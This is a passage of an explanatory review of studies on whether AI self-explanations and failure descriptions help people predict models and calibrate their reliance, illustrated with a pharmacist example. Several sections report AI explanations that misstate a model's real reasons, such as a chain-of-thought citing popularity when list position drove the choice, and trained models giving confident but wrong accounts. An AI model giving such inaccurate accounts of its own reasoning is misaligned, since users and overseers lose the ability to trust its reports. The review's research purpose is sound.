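In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (January 2026) gave a similar test to 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. They then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 0.05. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this increase may have come from considering the question a second time. Even so, the explanations seem to have made people much more confident that they understood the model without improving their understanding much. This would be harmful in practice, since someone confident in a false belief about a system has less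 reason to keep testing it.

Participants also wrote down how they had made their predictions. Explanations helped when they gave a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, but could mislead when they contained a striking detail irrelevant to the model's next answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

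Hong and Roth ran a larger version of the test with language models as judges. Only this version compared chain-of-thought with post-hoc explanation, and neither had a clear advantage. Chain-of-thought improved a weaker judge's accuracy by 30 points, and post-hoc explanation improved it by 32. For a stronger judge, the improvements were 15 and 16 points. Explanations improved the judges' accuracy far more than people's. However, the judges could apparently decline to guess, unlike the human participants, so part of their improvement may have come from being more willing to answer.

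*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) reported a very different result for chain-of-thought. Three open-weight models answered questions about short Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The researchers also tested feature highlights, which they turned into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the highlighted text. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

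| Explanation | Improvement across the three models (points) |
|---|---|
| Most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Highlights rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Chain-of-thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Chain-of-thought may have done so well here because both questions were about the same passage. In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The judge learned from the chain-of-thought that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine and so didn't answer the question, which is more a fact about the passage than about the model.

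A further test supports this interpretation. The chain-of-thought of one model, Llama 3, improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18 points on average. Most of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama 3. Similarly, a note that corrected the pharmacist's reading of the prescription would help her predict any competent system, but she wouldn't learn from it how her own system differs from others.

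### Explanations of unusual behaviour

Mayne's predictors could often rely on common sense, because the models made familiar kinds of judgement. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested explanations of surprising behaviour. They had an AI agent search models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour, then investigate it by editing the prompt and running the model again.

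For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code would do. The code named two numbers "max" and "min", although they were not a maximum and a minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

To test a model's explanation of its behaviour, the researchers gave another model the conversation and a proposed edit, and had it predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. They compared its predictions with and without the explanation. Explanations from the original versions of both tested models did not help any of the five predictors.

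The researchers then used the results of the agent's investigations to train these models to explain their behaviour better. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse. Strong predictors could already infer a lot from the conversation, and the trained models gave them confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Other researchers have tried training chains-of-thought to be more predictive, but more detailed explanations can lower a capable reader's accuracy, as they did here.

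Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Mayne's because the tasks differ, which seems likely. Obvious reasons are often the real ones when a model judges whether a patient has heart disease, but they are more likely to be false when it does something strange. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television programmes from a list and picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which its chain-of-thought called a big hit. The programme's position in the list mattered most. The model chose it in 30 of 30 attempts when it came first and in 4 of 30 when it came last.

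This is a problem for the calibrating use, because users most need help predicting strange behaviour. Even without explanations, the pharmacist can anticipate much of what a sensible system would do.

### Predicting an answer and predicting an error

All these tests measure how well people can predict a system's answers. To know when to rely on the system, a person also needs to know whether its answers will be right.

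Suppose Chen's model really does answer as if all birds could fly, and a reader has learned this from its explanation. She can predict that it will answer "yes" when asked whether a kakapo can fly. To know that this answer is wrong, she also has to know that the kakapo, a parrot from New Zealand, can't fly. A reader who doesn't know this could predict every answer correctly in the simulation test and still believe the model.

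She needs to know where the model's rule fails, but she doesn't need to know the truth about every bird. If she did, the explanation would be useless, because she would have no need to ask the model. She may know only that birds on islands without predators have often lost the ability to fly. From this she can infer that the model's rule is unreliable for island birds, and that she should look those up elsewhere. The pharmacist's training gave her this kind of knowledge, so she could distrust the system on interactions without knowing the right answer to each future prescription.

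A person can predict most of a system's answers without foreseeing any of its errors. If a system is right on 90% of questions, someone who knows the subject can predict 90% of its answers by assuming that it is always right. Hase and Bansal blocked this strategy by balancing the cases that the model got right and wrong. Mayne and colleagues made sure that the correct answer varied across their cases, which does not guarantee a mix of right and wrong answers from the model. When a reader's prediction accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain could come from foreseeing more of the system's errors or from predicting more of its correct answers. It helps her know when to distrust the system only if she foresees more errors.

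Conversely, a person can foresee errors without predicting answers. Someone who has seen a system fail on most questions about grammar can expect it to fail on the next one, even if she can't tell what it will answer.

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested how well people could predict a model that answered questions about pictures. The model had some consistent quirks, such as naming the main colour in a picture when asked about the colour of a small object. Some participants predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted its exact answer. They practised on 50 pictures and then took a test on 50 more.

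| Feedback during practice | Predicted whether the model would be right | Predicted its exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | 63% | 21% |
| Yes | 76% | 51% |

Feedback helped with both tasks. The explanations, which were maps of the parts of the picture that had influenced the answer or charts of the model's confidence in its top five answers, made no detectable difference to either task, whether or not people also got feedback. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations. Explanations in prose might do better, but these results suggest that people can learn a system's weaknesses more easily from its record than from pictures of its inner workings.

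Being able to predict a model's outputs may not help people notice when an output they are shown is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see the model's formula, and others saw only its estimates. People who saw a formula with just two features were the best at predicting the model's estimates. But people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model on unusual apartments, such as ones with more bathrooms than bedrooms, for which its estimates were much too high.

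The formula seems to have distracted people from the apartment. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual features, the difference almost disappeared. The study tested how well people check a current output, since participants could see the model's estimate before giving their own. Perhaps the same people would have recognised unusual apartments as a weakness if asked about the model in general.

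### Prediction tests and real decisions

A prediction test also makes people pay attention. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared such a test with one in which people made their own decisions. In both, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. It explained its judgement either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

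When 183 people predicted an AI's judgement of food, they were right 64% of the time, whether its explanations showed similar plates or listed ingredients. Another group judged the food themselves with the AI's advice. When that advice was wrong, people who saw similar plates still got the right answer 63% of the time, compared with 48% for people who saw lists of ingredients. This difference did not show up in the prediction test. People trusted the AI more with similar plates in the prediction test, but more with lists of ingredients when making their own decisions.

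Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have to predict what an AI will do can't avoid thinking about its explanations, whereas people making a decision can skip them. Their decision test measured how well people checked the AI's current outputs, so it doesn't show that prediction tests are a poor guide to reliance on later cases. But the point about attention also applies to later reliance. A pharmacist with a queue of customers might never read an explanation closely enough to learn what she would have learned from it in a laboratory.

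### The choice of cases and predictors

How much explanations seem to help depends on the test cases. Without explanations, people in Hong and Roth's January study predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers when the follow-up question changed only a word, such as "all" to "some". They predicted only 36%, which is worse than guessing, when the follow-up reversed an assumption of the original question. Explanations raised these figures by 2 and 4 points. They helped most, by 6 points, when the follow-up included additional facts, and they lowered accuracy by 2 points on one set of questions written by a language model.

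An explanation adds little to predictions about cases that are very similar to the original, and very different cases may test something other than the explanation. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that compares average lifespans to explain why a monkey would not outlive a human. Some people thought this was enough to predict its answer about turtles and sharks. Others pointed out that the explanation didn't give the lifespans the model would use for those animals.

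Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by changing at most two features, and avoided absurd cases by using real ones. But the pharmacist's next patient will usually differ from the last in far more than two ways. The ideal test for the pharmacist would use the prescriptions she is likely to see and give extra weight to those where misplaced trust would do the most harm. Chen and colleagues likewise recommend that users and developers choose test cases to suit their own purposes.

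Using models as predictors makes it possible to test thousands of explanations, but the evidence that they behave like people is mixed. When Chen and colleagues asked what answer an explanation implied, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Hong and Roth's human study instead asked for predictions of what the explained model would actually answer, and the judge model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Models may be better substitutes for people interpreting a text than for people forming expectations about a system.

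How much explanations help also depends on the predictor's ability. Hong and Roth's weaker judge gained twice as much from explanations as the stronger one, and in Karvonen's study the same explanations helped some predictors and harmed others. It is hard to tell how a human expert would compare with these predictors, because a pharmacist, for example, may know more than a small model about drugs but less about how language models tend to go wrong.

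Sun trains a model to act as the reader. This model has the same architecture as the one it predicts and learns from many examples with highlights. The highlights' score is how much more accurately it predicts than a copy trained without them. Such a reader could learn to exploit patterns that no person would notice, much as users in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment learn that highlighted punctuation means a wrong answer.

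Most of these predictors can also see the explanation while they predict, as could the people in Hong and Roth's study. Their success shows that the explanation contains useful information, but not that a reader would remember it. The pharmacist might read the system's reasons on Monday and not see another drug interaction until Friday. By then, she would have read dozens of other explanations, most of them about prescriptions the system got right.

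## Experiments that teach users where a system fails

The supplier could tell the pharmacist, before she starts or while she works, that the system is unreliable on drug interactions, so that she doesn't have to infer this from dozens of separate explanations. Describing a system's general behaviour is the most direct attempt to help users judge when to rely on it in future, because such descriptions are about later cases. They can work only if the failures follow a pattern that someone can find and users can learn.

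### Which failures people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the division between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. A boundary is parsimonious if it is simple to state. "Fails on young patients with low blood pressure" is more parsimonious than a rule that adds "and on old patients with high blood pressure". A boundary is stochastic if the system fails only some of the time inside the failure region, or sometimes fails outside it. It can also look stochastic to a user who can't see the features that determine the errors.

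To test how these properties affect learning, Bansal and colleagues had people play a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin classified each one as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button that worked out the answer but earned them nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The rule for defects was random, so players could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

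For one player, Marvin failed on small circles. She first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds. Players did better when one combination of features described the failures than when two did, and when the objects had fewer features. Players still improved with practice when Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fit the description and never on other objects. When it also failed on 15% of the other objects, the share of players who chose correctly stayed close to 50%.

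The payoffs may partly explain this last result. In that case, accepting an object outside the region earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so players gained little from learning the boundary. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players, so ordinary users may learn more slowly than the remaining players did.

These players learned from outcomes alone. The pharmacist's system is wrong on 70% of interaction cases and 20% of the others. The players found this kind of boundary hardest to learn, which is a good reason to tell the pharmacist about it.

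Some boundaries are easy to state but unexpected. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool, knowing they would earn 50 cents each time it succeeded.

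Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Average bids after failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and hard ones (25 cents) did not differ significantly. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept odd failures as long as the pattern is clear. But average bids measure overall reliance, so they can't show whether people bid less for the kind of diagram they had seen the tool fail on.

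### Lessons from selected examples

One way to teach a boundary is to choose cases that illustrate it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, start from a model of how a user decides whether to let the AI answer. She begins with a habit, such as relying on the AI when she is unsure. After some teaching, she compares each new case with the examples she has studied. The lesson of example *i* applies to a new case *z* if

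K(*z*, *z<sub>i</sub>*) > γ<sub>*i*</sub>

where K measures how similar the two cases are and γ<sub>*i*</sub> is how similar they must be for the lesson to carry over. If several examples apply, they vote, and the more similar ones count for more. If none applies, she falls back on her habit. A pharmacist who had studied the case of warfarin and ibuprofen might apply its lesson to warfarin and aspirin, but not to a pair of antidepressants.

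An algorithm then chooses the examples. It needs cases with known answers and an estimate of how well people do on each. At each step, it adds the example and surrounding range of similar cases that would most reduce the simulated user's errors. If the same decision is correct for all cases within each range, the algorithm provably achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement from the best possible set of the same size.

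In each lesson, the user answers the question, then learns whether she and the AI were right. She then sees words typical of the region and two cases at its edge that call for opposite decisions. Finally, she writes a rule in her own words.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on questions about Wikipedia passages, with 50 people in each of three groups. Their simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. After nine lessons, participants chose whether to answer each of 15 new questions themselves or let the AI answer. They could reread their own rules but saw neither the AI's answer nor any explanation of it, so their choices depended on what they had learned about the system.

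Of the 50, 25 wrote the right rules. The others wrote rules that were irrelevant, too broad or too narrow, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good at questions about musicians. In a group that studied examples with LIME highlights instead, 14 out of 50 wrote the right rules. Contrasting cases and descriptions of a region may make a pattern easier to see than highlights do, although the two groups also studied different examples.

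The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer. Taught participants averaged 58.2, compared with 57.6 for an untaught group who could see the AI's answers. Among the taught participants, those who wrote the right rules averaged 62.8 and the others 53.5, but people who write good rules may simply be better at answering questions. Even they often didn't follow their rules. When they let the AI answer, they averaged only 53.4, though they knew of topics on which it was always right.

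Mozannar and colleagues settled for tidy topics and a simulated AI because they had first analysed a leading model's errors on these questions and found only a few small regions of failure.

### Lessons in words

Half the participants couldn't put the weakness into words, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues automated that step in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). They collected data on how well people do without the AI and on when they rely on it. They then represented each case as a point in a space where similar cases lie close together, and searched for regions where a single rule, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would improve on what people already do.

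A language model describes each region after seeing examples from inside and outside it. The algorithm looks for cases that don't fit the description and has the model revise it. For one set of road images, the model first described highways at night in any weather. The algorithm found a counterexample, a city street full of cars, and the model improved the description by mentioning the lack of traffic.

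In the teaching stage, which the researchers call onboarding, users practise on a case from each region, get feedback, and read the region's description and recommended rule. In one experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred images, and in another they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw the recommended rule whenever a test case fell in one of the regions.

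| Who decided | Right on traffic lights | Right on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and recommendations, after onboarding | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Onboarding improved accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a significant gain, but made no difference on exam questions. Recommendations without onboarding seemed to lower exam results, although the drop was not significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

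Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons why onboarding didn't help with exams. GPT-3.5 was far more accurate than the participants, and its explanations often already included signs of doubt, such as a note that the question didn't specify which president. Participants working alone were right only 53% of the time, so there can't have been many subjects on which they would have done better by ignoring the advice.

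The success with traffic lights is also less certain than it looks, because practice may have produced much of the benefit. Another group practised on examples with feedback but got no descriptions of regions, and reached 80.4%. The researchers point out that this group did not significantly beat the untaught one, but the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of training could easily be due to chance.

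All participants in these experiments, including those who were taught nothing about the AI's failures, had read a card listing its accuracy overall and on certain kinds of case. For traffic lights, the card listed 62% accuracy on images with one to four lights and 86% on images with none. Participants could hardly use those figures, because they needed to know the answer to tell which figure applied. A useful description has to refer to something users can recognise before they know the answer.

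### Finding failures worth teaching

The exam result led Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, to ask which step had failed. They judge whether a group of cases is worth teaching about by two measures:

coverage = errors in the group / all the system's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / right answers in the group

In the pharmacist's 100 prescriptions, the system makes 30 errors, 14 of them in the 20 cases with interactions. A warning about interactions therefore has a coverage of 47% and an error ratio of 14/6, or 2.3. Extending the warning to all patients who take another medicine adds 20 cases without interactions, which raises the coverage to 60% but lowers the error ratio to 0.8.

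Stringham and colleagues treat a ratio of wrong to right answers of at least 0.5 as worth teaching, which means that the system is wrong at least one time in three. For the pharmacist, who is right on 60% of cases without the system, the threshold should be 0.67, the ratio at which the system is also right about 60% of the time.

They found that teachable failures exist. In the exam questions, every mathematics subject they examined met the threshold for GPT-3.5. On school mathematics problems, five skills met it and accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill met it and accounted for 11.2% of the errors, so a user who learned to avoid that skill would have no warning of almost nine-tenths of the model's mistakes.

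Automatic methods varied in how well they found these known failures. Asking a language model what the failed questions had in common came close, but the 2023 onboarding method did not. This may be another reason the exam lessons didn't help.

Stringham and colleagues also taught people about a model's failures in a user study. Participants got better at predicting when the model would be wrong, but their answers with its help did not become more accurate. People can know that they shouldn't rely on a model and still be unable to solve the problem themselves. That knowledge may be more useful outside an experiment, because a pharmacist who recognises a doubtful case can look it up or call the doctor.

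### Descriptions shown during use

Users don't have to remember where a system fails if they are told when they need to know. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people, who judged hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, some had a simulated AI's answers, and some had the answers and descriptions of where the AI failed.

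Each person saw 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. In the bird task, for example, it confused similar wrens with one another and did the same with similar woodpeckers. People in the third condition saw a warning on each of the ten cases in the weak groups, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

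On reviews and birds, people given descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone. On satellite images, where people alone were already right about 90% of the time, the difference was not significant. The warnings clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. In the review task, the AI did badly on reviews that were very short or had many exclamation marks, but knowing this didn't help people tell whether a particular review was fake.

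Cabrera and colleagues describe a more consistent effect on the 20 ordinary cases, where people with descriptions relied on the AI more. They suggest that the AI looks more dependable on other cases once its errors seem confined to particular groups. The evidence for this is weak, because the only significant differences on ordinary cases were in comparisons with people who had no AI. People with descriptions did about 7 points better on ordinary reviews and about 1 point better on ordinary satellite images than people who had only the AI's answers, and neither difference was significant.

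If the effect is real, it was useful here because the AI was 95% accurate on ordinary cases. It could be harmful where the descriptions are incomplete, because a pharmacist who has read a warning about interactions may assume everything else is safe and miss a weakness that nobody has found. In the camouflage experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who knew why an aid might err likewise relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have.

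### What each kind of explanation asks of the user

Cabrera and colleagues distinguish explanations of why a system produced an output from descriptions of what it tends to do. To calibrate her reliance using explanations of single outputs, a user has to read many of them, notice what they have in common, and work out whether it leads to errors. With a description of the system, she can skip these steps. She still has to recognise the cases it covers, unless the software flags them, and know what to do about them. Someone else must first find the failures, which requires many cases with known answers.

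Users who are told how a system works still need to be told where it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had read a structural description of the assistant understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

### When the system changes

An update can remove a weakness that a user has learned about and create a new one. Suppose the accuracy of the pharmacist's system rises from 30% to 80% on the 20 interaction cases, as in the earlier example, but falls from 80% to 50% on 20 children's prescriptions. The table shows how many of 100 prescriptions she gets right.

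| What she does | Right before the update | Right after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all the advice | 70 | 74 |
| Decides interaction cases herself | 76 | 70 |
| Decides children's prescriptions herself | 66 | 76 |

If she keeps following the old lesson, her total falls from 76 to 70, even though the system has become more accurate overall. If she no longer reads the advice on interactions, she also can't notice that that advice has become reliable.

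Bansal and colleagues found this effect in an earlier experiment, where updating to a more accurate model could reduce the team's performance. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the pharmacist's example, this share is at most 64 out of 70, because the new version gets at least 6 children's prescriptions wrong that the old one got right. Developers can penalise such new errors during training. Bansal and colleagues think a boundary that users can learn is often worth a small loss of accuracy.

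Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new descriptions with each update, but they did not test whether people can replace an old lesson with a new one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, recommends showing users where the AI has succeeded and failed in each domain as they work, instead of relying only on a summary given beforehand. This display could reveal both changes in the pharmacist's system, but only if it counted interactions and children's prescriptions separately and someone recorded how the cases turned out.

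## Experiments that make explanations wrong on purpose

A warning that an AI system fails on drug interactions helps a pharmacist only if it is true. But most experiments compare giving people an explanation with giving them none. If the explanation helps, its accuracy may not be the reason, because any extra text or highlighting might make people slow down or look at the case again. To find out whether accuracy matters, researchers have to show people both accurate and inaccurate explanations that look much the same.

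Averages can also hide the effect of accuracy. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looked for faults with the help of an AI that sometimes highlighted what it had found. Averaged over all trials, the highlights made no difference to performance. But they could help or harm, depending strongly on whether the AI and its highlights were right.

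### Wrong about the world or wrong about the system

An "incorrect explanation" can be wrong about the world or about the system. Suppose the pharmacist's system advises her to withhold ibuprofen from the patient on warfarin, but only because it treats the dose as too high. Its explanation is that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, which is true but isn't why the system gave the advice. The explanation gives her a good reason to accept the advice, but it also leads her to think that the system considers interactions, so she will rely on it to catch them even though that is where it is weakest.

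Suppose the system advises the pharmacist to dispense the ibuprofen because it applies a rule that ibuprofen never affects bleeding, and it gives her that reason. The explanation accurately describes how the system reached its advice, but the rule is false. The pharmacist knows this, so she can reject the advice and predict where else the system will go wrong. A trainee who didn't know about the interaction might accept the advice and come to believe the rule.

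An explanation that is wrong about the system mainly threatens readers' ability to calibrate their future reliance on it. If the explanation is wrong about the world instead, it mainly threatens their ability to check the current output, and only when they can't spot the error. Grouping both kinds as "incorrect" in an experiment may mix opposing effects.

Most experiments with deliberately wrong explanations don't manipulate faithfulness. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways an explanation can be correct: it can fit the AI's answer, be factually accurate, and mention things that are present in the case. An explanation could be correct in all three ways and still be unfaithful.

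### Wrong explanations and the decision at hand

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify birds in photographs, first alone and then with an AI's advice and an explanation. Each person saw 12 birds, three for each of the four combinations of right or wrong advice and correct or incorrect explanation.

Some participants read a short description of the bird. The researchers counted it as incorrect if it contained a factual error about the species the AI had named, such as giving a Cerulean Warbler a grey head. Other participants saw the three training photographs most similar to the bird, according to features extracted by a model. The researchers counted these as incorrect if at least two showed a different species from the one the AI had named.

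Oddly, this definition can count an explanation as incorrect even when it points to the right bird. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three photographs in the explanation showed Tennessee Warblers. The explanation counted as incorrect because it didn't match the AI's answer, though it would have been a very good clue for someone checking that answer.

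When the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong, correct photographs made non-experts more likely to switch to the AI's answer but had close to zero effect on experts. Correct descriptions also seemed to matter more to non-experts, though this difference was only borderline significant. Using assertive words like "definitely" in the explanation rather than cautious ones like "might be" made no detectable difference.

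When the AI's advice was wrong, correct photographs made people less likely to keep their own right answers, according to the negative coefficient that Morrison and colleagues report and their own coding. Their text says the opposite. The coefficient is more plausible, because if all three photographs show the species that the AI wrongly named, they support the mistake, whereas photographs of other birds suggest that something is wrong. An explanation that matches the answer would then help people when the answer is right and harm them when it is wrong. Descriptions had no detectable effect when the advice was wrong, and experts resisted wrong advice better than non-experts with either kind of explanation.

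Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Explanations considered harmful*, studied right answers with bad explanations more closely. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated ChatGPT that answered each one. In one puzzle, the simulation correctly chose "flowers" as the word to discard from a list, but said the other words were all colours when they were all names of flowers.

The students solved fewer puzzles when correct advice came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one. The difference was large. A randomly chosen student's score on the puzzles with good explanations would be higher than another student's score on those with misleading ones about 79% of the time. Some of this difference may come from the puzzles themselves, since the good and misleading explanations accompanied different puzzles.

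Cabitza and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a bad explanation spoils people's opinion of good advice. They also infer that students didn't notice the explanations were misleading, because the students' confidence in their answers did not fall significantly. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a student who found a misleading explanation convincing should have accepted the advice, which was right. Perhaps the explanations confused students in a way they couldn't put into words, but a study of 22 people could also easily have missed a modest fall in confidence.

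Students also had good reason to doubt an answer when they noticed that its explanation made no sense, even though this sometimes led them to reject a right answer. The simulated system's answer was wrong in six of the 12 cases with misleading explanations and right in all seven cases with good ones. In the bird experiment, by contrast, explanations were correct equally often for right and wrong advice, so a flawed explanation was no evidence against the advice. How much doubt a flawed explanation justifies depends on how often such explanations accompany wrong answers, a rate that the researchers set in these experiments but that real users have to learn.

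### Skill after the AI is gone

People who read wrong explanations for long enough may come to believe them. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 160 people and photographs of Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings. Participants read a description of each architectural style and classified six buildings alone. They then classified 12 more, with an AI's help in most groups, and another six alone. At the end they described each style in their own words, and a language model scored these descriptions.

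The AI's advice was always right. One group saw it with a correct explanation, and another saw it with an explanation that attributed features visible in the picture to the wrong style. A third group saw only the advice, and a fourth had no AI. Each group had 40 people. The table shows how many buildings they classified correctly and how well they described the styles.

| Help in the middle stage | Right before | Right in the middle stage | Right afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
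|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanations | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

After the AI was gone, people who had read incorrect explanations did 9 points worse than those who had read correct ones. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.085), and most of it existed before anyone saw the AI, when the group with correct explanations was already almost 7 points ahead. That group then improved by about 14 points, compared with 11 for the group with incorrect explanations. So incorrect explanations may have reduced people's improvement by 2 or 3 points, or not at all. The group that read them still ended up better at the task than it had been before, and better than people who had worked without AI.

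The researchers have changed their interpretation of this result. In the preprint, *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), they called the same difference significant and treated it as support for their hypothesis. In the published version, they write that the data do not support the hypothesis, although the abstract still mentions "impaired procedural knowledge", meaning a reduced ability to do the task.

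The evidence that incorrect explanations harm people's understanding is somewhat stronger. People who had read them described the styles significantly worse than those who had seen only the advice (54.6% against 62.4%). They also scored lower than people who had read correct explanations, but that difference could be due to chance. People seem able to learn to recognise a style from correctly labelled examples while picking up false ideas about what defines it.

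Even a large loss of skill would not show that people relied on the AI too much or too little. Participants got no advice on the last six buildings, so they had nothing to rely on there. They also could not have learned where the AI fails, because it never failed. Someone whose judgement has become worse should rely on an accurate system more. If the pharmacist's accuracy on ordinary prescriptions fell from 60% to 50% while the system's stayed at 80%, the pharmacist would have more reason to accept its advice on them.

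Wrong explanations could still harm later reliance indirectly, by teaching people false things about the world. If months of mistaken explanations had convinced the pharmacist that ibuprofen and warfarin don't interact, she would be worse at checking advice about them and at recognising her system's weakness. No participant in this experiment faced a decision like that.

The experiment does measure checking directly. Since the advice was always right, the middle column of the table also shows how often people accepted it. People with incorrect explanations rejected the advice in 14% of cases, significantly more often than people with correct explanations, who rejected it in 7.5%. They did not do significantly worse than people who saw only the advice, who rejected it in 12% of cases.

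### Heatmaps that point to the wrong place

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when explanations are wrong about the system, using a task in which participants couldn't rely on common sense. Each of the 200 participants saw a series of wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. The researchers had added a peak to every A line and a valley to every B line, at a random position. The rest of each line was random, with peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to identify.

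A coloured overlay, called a heatmap, showed which stretch of the line the AI had supposedly used. It didn't show whether that stretch contained a peak or a valley, so participants still had to look at the line and work out the rule. One group saw a heatmap that covered the right stretch exactly. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the right stretch. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike.

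Participants practised on 20 lines and learned the AI's label after each one. They then predicted the labels of 20 more lines, with heatmaps but without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Labels predicted correctly | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
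| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People shown heatmaps with 70% or 55% overlap predicted significantly worse than those shown heatmaps with 100% overlap. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points but data compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make little difference. They point out that accuracy fell by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55% overlap, and that they could rule out a fall of 10 points or more. But people with 70% overlap were only 4.4 points better than guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The losses from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were also similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. A steady decline that stops once people are guessing would fit the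 results just as well. The difference matters to developers because small improvements to a fairly accurate explanation would help users if the decline is steady, but not if there is a threshold.

Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, and most of the others were close to guessing. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75%. Less accurate heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Some participants described the coloured areas but not the line underneath, so they may not have understood how to use a heatmap.

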